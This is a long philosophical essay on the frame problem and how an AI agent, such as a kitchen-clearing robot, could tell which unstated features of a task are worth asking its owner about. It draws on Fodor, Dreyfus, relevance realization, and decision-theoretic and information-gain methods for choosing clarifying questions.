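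The theory works only if what comes to mind easily is, fairly often, what matters. Sperber and Wilson say this is true of people because evolution and learning have made us notice sudden noises more than constant ones, and our own children more than other people's. What comes easily to a robot depends on its designers and its training. If grey, bubbling dough makes the robot think of mould, it will reach a satisfactory conclusion about mould and move on. Cognitive effect also concerns how much a fact would change one's beliefs, whereas the owner would ask how much losing the dough would hurt.

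Their theory is stronger on communication, where a speaker's words raise definite expectations of relevance. That probably helps the robot choose between two readings of "clear the counter", but it helps much less with the starter, because the owner communicated nothing about it.

### Where to draw the limit

Relevance theory is one of several replies that appeal to bounded rationality, a standard of good reasoning that allows for limited time and memory. Dietrich and Fields argue that Fodor's view of the mind commits him to ideal rationality. Someone who gives up that ideal doesn't need to search everything and can use a heuristic, or rule of thumb, even though it sometimes misses things.

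Fodor replies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees, that a heuristic limit must be drawn somewhere and that human limitations do not explain where. A robot that considered asking only about objects worth more than twenty dollars would finish quickly. It might ask about a phone charger, but it would throw away the jar and the flowers without asking. This rule is as computationally manageable as a good one. Since fast rules are easy to find, we still need to explain why some limits include the right things.

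Fodor also objected that choosing a heuristic is itself a problem about relevance, so one would need another heuristic to choose it, and so on. This objection seems weaker, because a few features of a situation can trigger a heuristic without deliberation, as smoke triggers an alarm, although the triggers also have to be the right ones.

Designers of many AI programs of the time supplied "scripts" or "frames" in advance, which were stereotypes of familiar situations and what normally happens in them. Fodor dismissed these as "jumped-up habits". Dennett was kinder and thought that they worked well as long as events went as expected. When events did not, the programs behaved like insects carrying on with a routine that no longer made sense, until someone improved the design. The household notes in a modern robot's harness are somewhat like these scripts. They set a good limit on what the robot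 considers when it deals with the objects their writer had in mind.

### Many specialists at once

Shanahan and Baars think that Dennett's third robot has misled people. They call its design "absurd" because it works through a long list one item at a time. They favour a global workspace architecture, in which a great many specialized processes run at once. Each process detects one kind of thing and rates the relevance of what it finds, and the processes compete for access to a shared workspace. The workspace then sends the winner's information to all the others. Suppose someone sees an elephant in an inkblot. A step-by-step process would check for a face, then a butterfly, and so on. In a global workspace, a process that constantly checks for elephants responds to the blot, and the processes that find nothing produce no output, so the system doesn't need a list of what to ignore.

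They test the idea on computer models of analogy, a kind of thinking in which a useful comparison can come from any part of memory. In one model, called ARCS, the time needed to find a comparison could in the worst case grow as n²m⁴, where n is the number of stored cases and m is the size of the largest description. Doubling the number of stored cases would then quadruple the time, which they admit is worrying. Another model, MAC/FAC (short for "many are called, few are chosen"), scales better. A crude, fast filter compares the present case with all the stored ones in parallel, and a more careful comparison then chooses among the best matches. With enough parallel hardware, the time does not grow with the number of stored cases.

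This is the most convincing reply to the worry about speed, and it weakens premise 5 a good deal. It is less satisfying as an account of which process wins access to the workspace. For the jar to get in, the robot needs a process that responds to live cultures, or at least to things that people look after, and that process must beat the one that has detected mould in the same jar. Since every process rates its own relevance, the ratings have to be on a common scale, which here should reflect what the owner would mind. Shanahan and Baars spread the judgement of relevance over many processes, but although resemblance is a sufficient standard for the elephant, they don't explain where each process gets its standard.

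### Whether people solve it

Dennett acknowledges that people miss things too. Clever people plan how to move a piano and then get stuck on an obstacle they could easily have foreseen. He suspects that people stay out of trouble less through good planning than through remembered lore and frequent checks. Even so, they "must know enough to call up the right lore at the right time". Shanahan and Baars call human fallibility a "red herring" because the problem is to explain how people ever manage to pick out relevant information.

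How much fallibility matters depends on the problem, and the discussion contains at least three. One is the computational problem of how a reasoner can keep its search small enough to finish. People manage this, and so would the robot with the twenty-dollar rule. Another is the epistemological problem, which in its strict form is how a reasoner can be sure it has considered what is relevant and missed nothing important. People do not solve that one and seldom try. Scientists do try, but it takes teams of them many years, and they still get things wrong.

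If premise 6 means that people routinely meet this strict standard, it is false, and Fodor's conclusion about computation does not follow. If it means only that people do fairly well, premise 4 is too strong, because people can do fairly well without consulting everything they believe.

The third problem is about how knowledge is stored. Dennett asks how to represent what one knows so that the right parts come up at the right times, and remarks that a walking encyclopedia that can't do this will walk over a cliff. People solve this problem well enough for daily life, though nobody fully understands how. The way they store knowledge also helps to explain why their heuristics work. Two robots might know the same facts and follow the same rule of considering the first five things that come to mind. One has filed its knowledge by appearance, so the jar brings up plaster, glue, mould, wet cement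 and old porridge, and the robot is unlikely to ask about it. The other is likely to ask, because it has filed its knowledge by what people do in kitchens and thinks of bread, yeast, feeding times, a recipe, and a neighbour who looked after somebody's starter over the holidays.

An agent that asks questions therefore doesn't have to meet Fodor's standard. It only has to do about as well as a considerate person would in an unfamiliar kitchen, without proving that it has found every question worth asking. Fodor's argument gives no good reason to think that a machine can't do this. His argument is about computation over sentence-like symbols, and a language model has no list of stored sentences to search, though some philosophers think the problem arises for neural networks too. The model that Kwon and colleagues used for tidying a desk generated a question about whether the car was made of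 Lego without first rejecting thousands of other questions. Presumably the question came up because the model was trained on text by people who build such things and are proud of them.

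## Dreyfus and the claim that relevance depends on concerns

The model that asked whether a car was made of Lego had learned from people who care about such things, but presumably did not care about the car. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticizing AI research in the 1960s, held that people find what is relevant because things matter to them. He taught a course on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and recalls in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) that students from the university's AI laboratory told him they were succeeding where philosophers had failed. Marvin Minsky, who ran the laboratory, expected a few million facts about objects and their uses to give a machine common sense. Dreyfus thought the real problem was knowing which of those facts were relevant in a given situation.

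### The regress of contexts

Minsky proposed sorting the facts into frames, or stereotypes of familiar situations such as a birthday party. Dreyfus objected that a program must recognize a birthday party before it can use the frame for one. It might go by the cake and the candles, but the room has thousands of other features, and to pick out those two the program would need another frame for recognizing situations. In a passage from 1992 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Dreyfus calls this "a regress of contexts". In the kitchen it might go like this:

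1. The robot should ask about the jar if the owner bakes bread.
2. It can recognize a baker's kitchen by the scales and the large sack of flour.
3. Those are useful clues only if the robot is trying to find out how the owner lives. An electrician in the same kitchen would ignore the flour and look at the sockets.
4. So the robot must first recognize what sort of occasion this is, and for that it needs other clues, which it must again pick out from everything in the room.

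Fodor worried that anything the robot knows might be relevant to the jar. Dreyfus argued that the robot cannot even begin to work out what is relevant. Programmers in the 1960s and early 1970s avoided this problem by confining their programs to "micro-worlds", small artificial settings in which they had decided beforehand what could matter.

The regress arises only if a program has to settle the context before it can select features, and needs a separate rule each time. But a system could work out the context and the relevant features together. People reading bad handwriting use the likely word to identify the letters and the letters to identify the word. Similarly, a rough guess that this is a keen cook's kitchen could make the flour stand out, and noticing the flour could then improve the guess. Dreyfus's argument is therefore strong against programs that select frames by rule, but much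 weaker against systems that adjust context and features together. Concerns also play no part in the argument. It shows that something other than another rule has to stop the regress, but Dreyfus needed a further argument to establish what that is.

### Why people do not get stuck

He found one in Heidegger and in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Heidegger claimed that in a room we first deal with the "for writing", the "for going in and out" and the "for illuminating", rather than with a desk, a door and a lamp. Someone leaving the room goes through the door without noticing it as an object. Likewise, a hammer is what it is because of its connection to nails, to the purpose of building things, and to the skill of using it. People grow up among these tools and practices, so they don't have to work out from a neutral inventory what a hammer has to do with a nail.

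Merleau-Ponty added that as people learn, situations come to look different to them, and each calls for its own response. They do not store a description of what they have learned. For example, what we learn by finding our way around a city shows up in how the city looks to us. If a response turns out badly, we learn to draw a finer distinction between situations. Dreyfus concludes that creatures with bodies like ours live in a world already organized "in terms of their needs, interests, and bodily capacities".

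A baker who sees the jar may think at once that it needs feeding. The baker doesn't first see a glass cylinder of grey paste and then attach a value to it. Heidegger warned that values added in this way are only more meaningless facts, and Dreyfus used the warning against AI. The warning applies to the property Minds(owner, change) that a designer might add to the robot's logic. The robot could learn from this property that the owner would mind losing the jar, but not whether it may put the jar in the fridge or screw the lid down tight.

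This is a fair criticism of labels, but it is less damaging to a richer representation that covers feeding times, the gas that builds up under a tight lid, and what people say when a flatmate has thrown their starter away. These are the connections that Dreyfus says the label leaves out.

### Three readings of a strong thesis

Dreyfus's view suggests that only a being with human-like concerns could know which unstated features are worth asking about. If that is true, a machine without such concerns cannot make up for the lack by asking questions. But this strong thesis can mean at least three things.

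- **Having concerns.** The agent must itself mind things, roughly as people do.
- **Representing concerns.** The agent needs a working model of what people mind, but doesn't have to mind anything itself. A dentist without any fear of needles can know which patients to warn.
- **Tracking concerns.** The agent's questions need only fall on the things people mind, in a wide range of situations, whatever goes on inside it.

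Dreyfus's account of skilled people supports the claim about having concerns as a description of how people recognize what is relevant, but it doesn't show that there is no other way. Even among people, concerns and recognizing relevance are less closely linked than the strong thesis requires. A guest who has never baked has a body, skills and plenty of concerns, and may still throw the jar away. Another guest, who finds dead flowers morbid, may ask about the vase because bereaved friends have kept flowers.

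A defender of Dreyfus could answer that the second guest has lost something before and understands the flowers through that loss. That may well be true of people, but the main question is whether a being that has never lost anything could reach the same understanding from what people have said about their losses.

### Robots without a stored model

In the 1980s, some roboticists tried to do without stored descriptions of the world. Rodney Brooks, at MIT, built robots that kept consulting their sensors, on the principle that "the best model of the world is the world itself". Brooks said the robots handled the frame problem by having no internal record that could go out of date. Dreyfus considered this approach an important advance. However, the robots responded only to a small set of fixed features that their sensors could pick up, rather as ants do, so in his view they "finesse rather than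 solve the frame problem".

Dreyfus made the same complaint about Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that plays a computer game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi represents a block by its role in what the player is doing, regardless of which block it is. When a block in the right role comes close, a rule triggers a kick. Agre took this idea from Heidegger's account of everyday activity, and Dreyfus admitted that Agre had understood part of Heidegger better than he had. But the program learns nothing, and Agre and Chapman decided in advance everything that could matter in the game.

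These criticisms raise the standard for tracking people's concerns. A kitchen robot that always asks about jars would do well at this counter, but its questions would be a nuisance in a jam factory. To track what people care about, the robot has to change its questions when the significance of a jar changes. The criticisms don't show that such a robot would itself have to care about jars.

Michael Wheeler, whose 2005 book Dreyfus was reviewing, was more hopeful about this kind of robotics. He believed that a Heideggerian science of the mind was already emerging in laboratories that studied bodies and their surroundings together. He still accepted "action-oriented" representations, which help solve a particular practical problem. Dreyfus discussed this approach under the heading "Pseudo Heideggerian AI".

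Wheeler also addressed what he called the "inter-context" frame problem, which arises when an agent has to move between open-ended contexts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed a system in which each part influences many others and is influenced by them in turn. This is a reasonable answer to the regress, because such a system doesn't have to fix the context before it selects features. It also doesn't require the machine to have concerns, since it only describes how the system is organized. But it doesn't explain why this mutual influence should settle on the things that matter, since the parts of a weather system also influence one another.

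Dreyfus preferred the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. In Freeman's model, the brain records what is significant as a repertoire of attractors, which are patterns formed by past experience that its activity tends to settle into. This suggests that the standard for what is significant comes from the system's history, but it leaves open what sort of system could have that history.

### Relevance realization

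More recently, Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) call the ability to determine what is relevant "relevance realization." In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, they argue that explaining this ability is a problem throughout cognitive science and is becoming the test of what counts as cognitive. They compare relevance to biological fitness: no feature is relevant in every situation, just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment. There can therefore be no general theory of which things are relevant, but there can be a theory of how a mind realizes relevance, as natural selection is a theory of how animals come to fit their environments. On their account, an agent has competing strategies, such as focusing on one thing or spreading its attention, and keeps shifting resources to whichever is working.

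John Vervaeke later co-wrote a paper that found this account incomplete. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, object that it takes an agent with goals for granted, and that it still treats the distribution of effort as an algorithm. They make a stronger claim, that no algorithm can completely capture how living things realize relevance. Organisms live in a "large world" of ill-defined problems, while an algorithm works in a "small world" whose terms somebody has already defined. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

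1. The features that might be relevant in a large world form an indefinite collection, which nobody can state in advance as a mathematical set.
2. Relevant features have no property in common by which a program could pick them out.
3. A program could search for the right limits to its search, but that is a new search, which needs limits of its own, and so on without end.
4. Rules of thumb don't help, because an agent has to know what kind of problem it faces before it can choose one.
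5. Organisms do realize relevance, so they must do it by something more than computation.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that relevance comes from the way organisms make and maintain themselves. An organism has to keep itself alive, which gives it goals of its own and makes some things good or bad for it. Even a bacterium that meets food and poison in the same place has a conflict to resolve. A machine has only the purposes that people give it, and anything that wants nothing, they write, "cannot realize what is relevant for you".

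This is the most direct argument for having concerns, but it doesn't support the strong thesis as it stands. If bacteria realize relevance, the concerns required need not be human-like, and having them wouldn't be enough to help someone with funeral flowers. The argument is also about what is relevant *to the agent*, whereas the robot has to find out what is relevant to its owner. A powerful drive to preserve itself might make the robot worse at that. Jaeger and colleagues also accept that an algorithm can mimic relevance realization, at least superficially. An agent that mimicked it well enough would track people's concerns.

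There are also objections to the argument itself:

- **The word "completely".** As with Fodor's argument, the robot only has to do as well as a considerate guest, and an algorithm could fall short of the full process and still reach that level.
- **Lists.** The robot doesn't need a list of every feature that might matter. It needs to respond sensibly to what its camera shows, including things nobody foresaw, and how well it does so is a matter for experiment.
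- **The endless search.** Jaeger and colleagues say that bacteria got their sense of good and bad from trial and error over countless generations. No bacterium ever searched for the limits of its search. If selection among ancestors can stop the regress for a bacterium, it is hard to see why training could not stop it for a machine. The machine's goals would still come from outside, but that affects whose goals they are, not whether the search ends.
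- **Gödel.** Jaeger and colleagues compare their claim to Gödel's theorem that any sufficiently rich formal system leaves some truths unprovable. It is only an analogy. The theorem concerns proof, and it doesn't show that living things can do anything a program can't.

Computationalists would add that a computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including an organism. Jaeger and colleagues reply that simulating a process differs from being one, much as a map differs from the land. But if all that matters is which questions get asked, a simulation that produced the same questions as the organism would be enough.

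### Counting Dracula's victims

In September 2026, Theologitis, Light and colleagues published *Realize What Matters*, which turns the theory into a program for answering questions about collections of documents too long for a language model to read at once. They cite Jaeger and colleagues for the idea that relevance emerges as an agent interacts with its surroundings.

Their running example is Bram Stoker's novel *Dracula*, which consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. The task is to count the people Dracula killed on the voyage to England and during his stay there. A ship's log describes the crew disappearing one by one and ends with the captain's plan to tie his hands to the wheel. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse lashed to the helm. On its own, the newspaper story could describe an ordinary accident at sea.

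In the method, called R3CON, a language model first summarizes what each document contributes to the question. It then summarizes each document again, using the earlier summaries of all the others but not that document's own, so that it reads the document afresh. In this second round, the model identifies the corpse as the captain. The program then chooses a structure for the evidence, such as a table of deaths, and works from that. It found all thirteen victims, which none of the nine rival methods did. On two benchmarks with large sets of real documents, it beat the best rival by about 20 and 8 percentage points.

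The program faces a small version of Dreyfus's regress, because what matters in each document depends on what the others contain. It handles this by starting with rough summaries and revising them, and two rounds are enough. This is good evidence that the circular dependence between features and context need not stop a machine. But people give the program its documents and a question that specifies that deaths matter. The kitchen robot gets no such help, since its owner's request doesn't specify that living dough or mementos of the dead matter.

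### Whether the problem reaches trained networks

R3CON relies on a neural network, whereas most of the arguments so far are about programs that follow explicit rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) and Samuels (2010) for the argument that the frame problem arises in neural networks too. By contrast, Horgan and Tienson suggest that treating a network as a dynamical system, whose state changes continuously under many influences, might lead to a non-classical solution.

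At least part of the problem probably remains, because storing knowledge in a network's connection strengths doesn't by itself solve Dennett's problem of calling up the right parts at the right time.

The mechanism in current language models does deal with the regress. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, a Heideggerian study of machine learning, grants that attention, the operation at the centre of these models, can find relevant features without endless rules for specifying contexts. A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token i, it computes a list of numbers called a query, qᵢ, and for each token j another list called a key, kⱼ. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the square root of the length of the lists, d, to get a score:

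sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the first contributes most to how the model processes token i. The model runs many of these operations in parallel, each with its own learned way of scoring how relevant tokens are to each other. No rule has to identify the context first, because every token in view can affect how the model processes the others.

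However, attention distributes weight only over what is in the input. If the input contains only a photograph of the jar, the idea that somebody feeds it every morning has to come from what the network learned in training. So attention mostly removes the worry about getting started, but it leaves open whether training gives the model a good enough standard of what people mind.

### Absorbed or imitated

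One reason to think that it does is that people write about what matters to them and leave out what doesn't. Someone who asks an online forum how to revive a neglected sourdough starter mentions the flour, the temperature and the two weeks they were away, but not which way the mug handles were pointing. A model that learns to predict millions of such posts can learn which details people mention, in what circumstances, and how upset they are when things go wrong, without anyone writing rules for it.

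Some of this fits Dreyfus rather well. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* contrasts giving a machine rules for recognizing a strawberry (is it red, is it dimpled?) with showing it many strawberries until it can recognize one, and connects the second method with his critique. Many AI researchers expect more from "world models", systems that learn physics and cause and effect, than from models of language. The blog essay *Being-in-the-World-Model*, by millermanschool, argues that Heidegger would rank language models higher, because by "world" he meant a horizon of meaning. The kitchen example offers some support for this, since a perfect physical simulation of the jar would predict every bubble without showing that anyone would miss the jar.

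Shakeri argues that a model calculates relevance without caring about it, and that a system without care, in Heidegger's sense of having something at stake in one's own existence, can't ask whether it is pursuing the wrong goal. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) argues similarly that understanding language requires what the philosopher John Haugeland called "giving a damn". Both arguments may be correct about what understanding is, but neither gives much reason to expect a model to ask the wrong questions. Shakeri explicitly accepts that the engineering works and asks what the machine is doing when it succeeds.

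Shakeri also distinguishes uncertainty, which a model can express as 60% for one interpretation and 40% for another, from ambiguity, which calls for judgement and commitment. The distinction seems to matter more for deciding than for asking. A robot that estimates a 40% chance that the dough is alive already has a reason to ask, and it can leave the commitment to the owner.

*Machines of Meaning* (2024) raises a more practical difficulty, which it calls the "prediction frame problem". It argues that language models remain limited to their training data, while people keep giving symbols new meanings as they use them. In the kitchen, the chipped mug at the back might be the one that the children call "the captain" and that nobody is allowed to wash, which no training text mentions. A human guest wouldn't know this either, but might still wonder why anybody keeps a chipped mug when there are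 six good ones. The model needs that more general knowledge of why people keep damaged things, and it can read about the captain in the household notes if someone has written it down.

Imitation could still fail the owner. A model may be able to explain, when asked, that grey, bubbling dough is often a cherished starter, and yet throw the jar away while clearing the counter. Dennett's first robot similarly knew that the bomb was on the wagon but did not use that knowledge when it acted. *ProRAC* (2025) reports that language models' errors in reasoning about actions still resemble the frame, ramification and qualification problems. A person who cares about bread would probably stop at the sight of the jar without being prompted, and this is perhaps the best reason to think that concerns contribute something that knowledge alone does not. It does not show that a machine needs concerns, because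 training or a standing rule in the harness might also make a model check before it destroys something.

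## The decision theory of asking and what it takes for granted

A robot with a standing rule to check before it destroys anything would ask about the jar, but it would ask about the half apple too. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to tell which checks are worth the owner's time. It uses the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by learning an answer before it acts. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to the 1960s and apply it to agents built on language models. With slightly different symbols, their formula is

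Net value of q = Σᵣ P(r | q) · maxₐ EU(a | bᵣ) − maxₐ EU(a | b) − c

- q is a question, and r is a reply the principal might give to it.
- b is what the agent believes now. It gives a probability to each possibility in the agent's hypothesis space, the set of possibilities about the principal's wishes that the agent can consider.
- bᵣ is what the agent would believe after hearing reply r.
- EU(a | b) is the expected utility of act a. To get it, the agent takes how good the act would be under each possibility, multiplies by the probability of that possibility, and adds up the results.
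- maxₐ means that the agent takes the act with the highest expected utility.
- P(r | q) is how likely the agent thinks reply r is, and Σᵣ adds up over all the replies.
- c is the cost of asking, mainly the principal's time and patience.

The net value of a question is the expected utility of the best act after the answer, minus that of the best act now, minus the utility lost by asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts at once if no question has a positive net value.

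An answer has no value if it couldn't change what the agent does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a similar condition but also counts answers that change what the agent is authorized to do. A robot may still need its owner's explicit permission even when it is sure the owner would agree.

### The jar in numbers

Suppose throwing the jar away gains 1 point if it holds rubbish and loses 50 if it holds a sourdough starter. Leaving the jar where it is scores 0 either way, and asking the owner subtracts 0.5 from the score. The robot assigns probability p to the jar holding a starter, and it trusts the owner to answer correctly.

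| Choice | If rubbish | If a starter | Expected score | At p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin it | 1 | −50 | 1 − 51p | −4.1 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then bin or leave it | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 − p | 0.4 |

At p = 0.1, without asking, the robot does best to leave the jar, which scores 0. With an answer, it would bin the jar nine times in ten and leave it otherwise, averaging 0.9. The net value of the question is therefore 0.9 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.4.

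Asking beats leaving the jar if 0.5 − p > 0, so p must be below 0.5. It beats binning the jar if 0.5 − p > 1 − 51p, so p must be above 0.01. The robot should therefore ask if p is between 0.01 and 0.5, bin the jar if p is lower, and leave it alone if p is higher.

This range is wide, so the robot doesn't need a precise estimate. Whether it thinks one in fifty such jars is a starter or one in three, it will ask.

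### When the possibility is missing

If "starter" is removed from the hypothesis space, the robot still considers spoiled porridge, forgotten pancake batter and old wallpaper paste, and binning the jar gains 1 in each case. Binning remains the best act whatever reply the robot imagines, so the answer is worth nothing. The net value of the question is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the robot bins the jar without asking.

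If ten out of a hundred such jars are starters, this robot expects a total score of 100 but gets −410. A robot that considers starters and sets p to 0.1 asks every time and scores 40. Both robots apply the same formula correctly.

Leaving a possibility out is worse than giving it a low probability. A robot with p = 0.005 would also bin the jar, but it could switch to asking if the stakes or the evidence changed. If the loss were 200 instead of 50, asking would be better than binning at any p above 0.0025. The robot would also ask if it noticed a large sack of flour and such a sack were ten times as likely in the kitchen of someone who keeps a starter as in other kitchens, because p would rise to nearly 0.05. A robot without the hypothesis has no probability to raise when it sees the flour and no loss to multiply by that probability.

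The robot doesn't need exactly the right hypothesis, though. Suppose it has never heard of starters but thinks there is a 20% chance that the jar holds porridge the owner means to eat, with a loss of 5 if it throws the porridge away. Binning then scores −0.2 and asking scores 0.3, so it asks "Shall I throw this out?" and learns about the starter from the reply. The robot only needs to consider some possibility in which binning the jar would upset somebody enough to make asking the better choice. This makes its task easier than the objection suggests, although the porridge hypothesis is also a belief about what people want.

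### Where the numbers come from

The formula takes p and the loss of 50 as given, and both are facts about human concerns. A microscope could show that the dough is full of live yeast, but so is plenty of spoiled food. The dough is a starter because somebody feeds it and intends to keep feeding it. So p depends on how many people keep starters, what their kitchens look like, and how often they let the jar look neglected.

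The flour and water in the jar cost very little. If the robot valued the jar at its replacement cost of 0.4, asking would never be worth 0.5, whatever the value of p. The loss of 50 reflects months of care and how the owner would feel on finding the jar gone. The cost of asking also depends on the owner, and would be higher if the owner were on the phone.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the owner wants the half apple, and throwing it away by mistake loses only 1. Binning it scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while asking scores 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The robot is less sure about the apple than about the jar, but it should ask only about the jar because a mistake there would lose more.

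Dong and colleagues get many of their numbers from the language model. The model writes a few candidate questions, assigns a probability to each possibility, and predicts how the user would reply if that possibility were true. It then estimates the probabilities again as if the user had given each reply. In tests with models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

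But the tests mostly supplied the possibilities. The model had to identify one of 100 animals or one of 15 diseases, or predict which of three flights a user would choose, given eight features of each flight. In a shopping test, the researchers deleted details from the request that a shopper would expect to be asked about, such as size and colour. The results are good evidence that a model can weigh possibilities sensibly, but much weaker evidence about whether it would think of the right ones in a stranger's kitchen.

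### The price of asking everything

The robot could try to make up for a poor hypothesis space by asking about everything it can describe. Asking about 25 properties, such as position, contents, age and owner, for each of forty of the objects on the counter would take 1,000 questions. These would cost 500 in all and, at twenty seconds each, would take more than five and a half hours.

Even if the answers prevented the loss of the pills, the flowers and the starter, at 50 each, the robot would have spent 500 to save 150. Asking one question about each pair of objects would add 390. And if "someone feeds this" is not among the 25 properties, the robot might still throw out the starter.

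### Choosing the question that splits the guesses

A language model can come up with possibilities that no designer listed. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, use this ability to choose questions. (LLMs are large language models.) They suspect that models are better at producing solutions than at producing clarifying questions, perhaps because such questions are rare in the text the models learn from. Their method therefore starts with solutions:

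1. The model writes a number of different solutions that all fit the request.
2. It writes several candidate questions.
3. For each question, the model or another program works out what answer each solution implies.
4. The agent asks the question whose answers split the solutions most evenly, adds the reply to the request, and starts again.

One of their examples is a request to remove from a list of numbers "all elements that occur more than once". Given the list 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, some programs return only the 3, while others keep one copy of each number and return 4, 3, 5. Asking the user what the result should be for that list separates the two groups.

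A question's score is its expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the solution. If each answer fits a share f of the solutions, the score in bits is −Σ f log₂ f. With twenty solutions and a yes-or-no question, a 10–10 split scores 1 bit, an 18–2 split scores about 0.47, and a 20–0 split scores 0.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the method on a guessing game in which a model had to identify an animal by asking ten yes-or-no questions. Before each question, the method sampled twenty possible animals and five possible questions. The score depended on where the right animal appeared in the model's list of ten guesses, from 10 for first place to 0 if it was missing. With GPT-3.5, the method scored 6.2 on average, against 4.9 when the model asked the question it judged best. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 6.8 and 5.5, but that model did almost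 as well (6.6) when it wrote five questions and picked one by its own judgement.

They also tested it on programming problems, using a correct program in place of the user. Each question proposed an input and output, and the correct program confirmed or rejected the pair. The table gives the percentage of the models' programs that passed hidden tests.

| Problems | Model | Before asking | After four of the model's own questions | After four questions chosen by the split |
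|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (HumanEval) | GPT-3.5 | about 44 | 70.8 | 85.6 |
| Simple (HumanEval) | GPT-4o-mini | about 70 | 79.6 | 81.5 |
| Harder (APPS) | GPT-3.5 | about 32 | 62.4 | 71.3 |
| Harder (APPS) | GPT-4o-mini | about 36 | 62.9 | 75.3 |

Both models are now old. The stronger one gained little from the method on the simple problems but 12 points on the harder ones, so the method may still be useful with better models. It also takes more computing. In the guessing game, each question needed about 125 calls to the model instead of one.

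A robot using this method can't ask about a feature on which all the samples agree. Suppose its model generates twenty plans for clearing the counter, and all twenty put the jar in the bin. The question "Should I keep the jar?" has the same answer under every plan, so it scores zero, even if the model generated the question itself.

Sampling more widely helps to some extent. If the model would keep the jar in 2% of its plans, a sample of twenty misses that possibility about two times in three, while a sample of two hundred would nearly always include it. Kobalczyk and colleagues got more varied samples by asking the model for a "diverse, and representative" set. They also got better results when they counted every sampled animal equally. Weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities lowered the GPT-3.5 score from 6.2 to 4.1. Equal weighting lets an unusual idea count as much as any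 other, but only if the idea is in the sample.

Information gain also doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. If one plan in twenty keeps the jar, the question about the jar scores 0.29 bits. A question about whether the cups go in the cupboard or the dishwasher scores 1 bit if the plans divide evenly, so the robot asks about the cups, even if a mistake about the jar would be worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* also scores questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. This works well if all mistakes are about equally bad, as they are in a guessing game. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that they don't settle how an agent should notice that a task is ambiguous or when it should stop asking.

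### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Economists and philosophers have studied agents whose list of possibilities is incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* counts an agent as aware of a possibility only if the agent could consider it in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. On this definition, someone who has forgotten a possibility is unaware of it, and so is someone who knows about starters but doesn't think of them while clearing a counter.

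Their example is a conservationist who is deciding whether to release a moth to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not whether it might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Standard decision theory can tell her what to do given her probabilities, but it takes her list of possibilities as given and doesn't tell her that anything is missing. (Australia released such a moth in the 1920s, and it did eradicate the cactus. Some other imported species worked out badly.)

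If the conservationist doesn't even suspect a gap, it can't affect her reasoning. The theory is more useful once a new possibility has come to mind, but ordinary Bayesian learning can't add that possibility, because it only uses evidence to change the probabilities of possibilities already on the list. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for adding possibilities. In their model, a state of the world specifies the result of each available act. If a robot can bin the jar or leave it, and considers only two results, a clear counter and a cluttered one, there are 2² = 4 states. Once it discovers a third result, an upset owner, there are 3² = 9.

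Their rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. Suppose the robot thinks the jar is 80% likely to hold spoiled food and 20% likely to hold paste. It then learns that people keep starters and gives a 10% probability to the jar holding one. Spoiled food falls to 72% and paste to 18%, so spoiled food is still four times as likely as paste.

The rule doesn't supply the 10%. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply an agent's first probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the robot still lacks the number it needs. If it assigned the starter a probability of 0.5%, it would bin the jar. At 10% it would ask, and at 60% it would leave the jar alone.

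Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, deny that even the part about relative probabilities is a general requirement of rationality. In a counterexample from *Beyond Uncertainty*, someone wonders whether their partner and a friend are having an affair or are just warm friends, and then realizes that the two may be meeting to plan a surprise party. That thought should make an affair less likely relative to friendship, though neither possibility is new. Similarly, a robot that learns about starters should become less inclined to think that the owner neglects food, and should look again at the cloudy bottle in the fridge.

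### A reserve for "something else"

An agent can also suspect that its list is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add a result called "none of the above". The agent can't describe this result but can give it a probability and a utility. A low utility expresses fear of the unknown, and a high one expresses excitement. In their model, a discovery can leave the agent feeling either less or more ignorant.

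Steele and Stefánsson think such a reserve can cover only what an agent suspects it might be missing, because no agent could grasp everything it has left out. They argue that the reserve can still rest on evidence, such as a record of unpleasant surprises in similar situations. One of their examples is a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policy-maker might favour this under every outcome she can describe and still reasonably decide against it, because major new technologies have had bad effects that nobody foresaw. They also argue that if an agent expects to prefer a different choice once it has thought of more possibilities, and nothing else about it will have changed, it should prefer that choice now.

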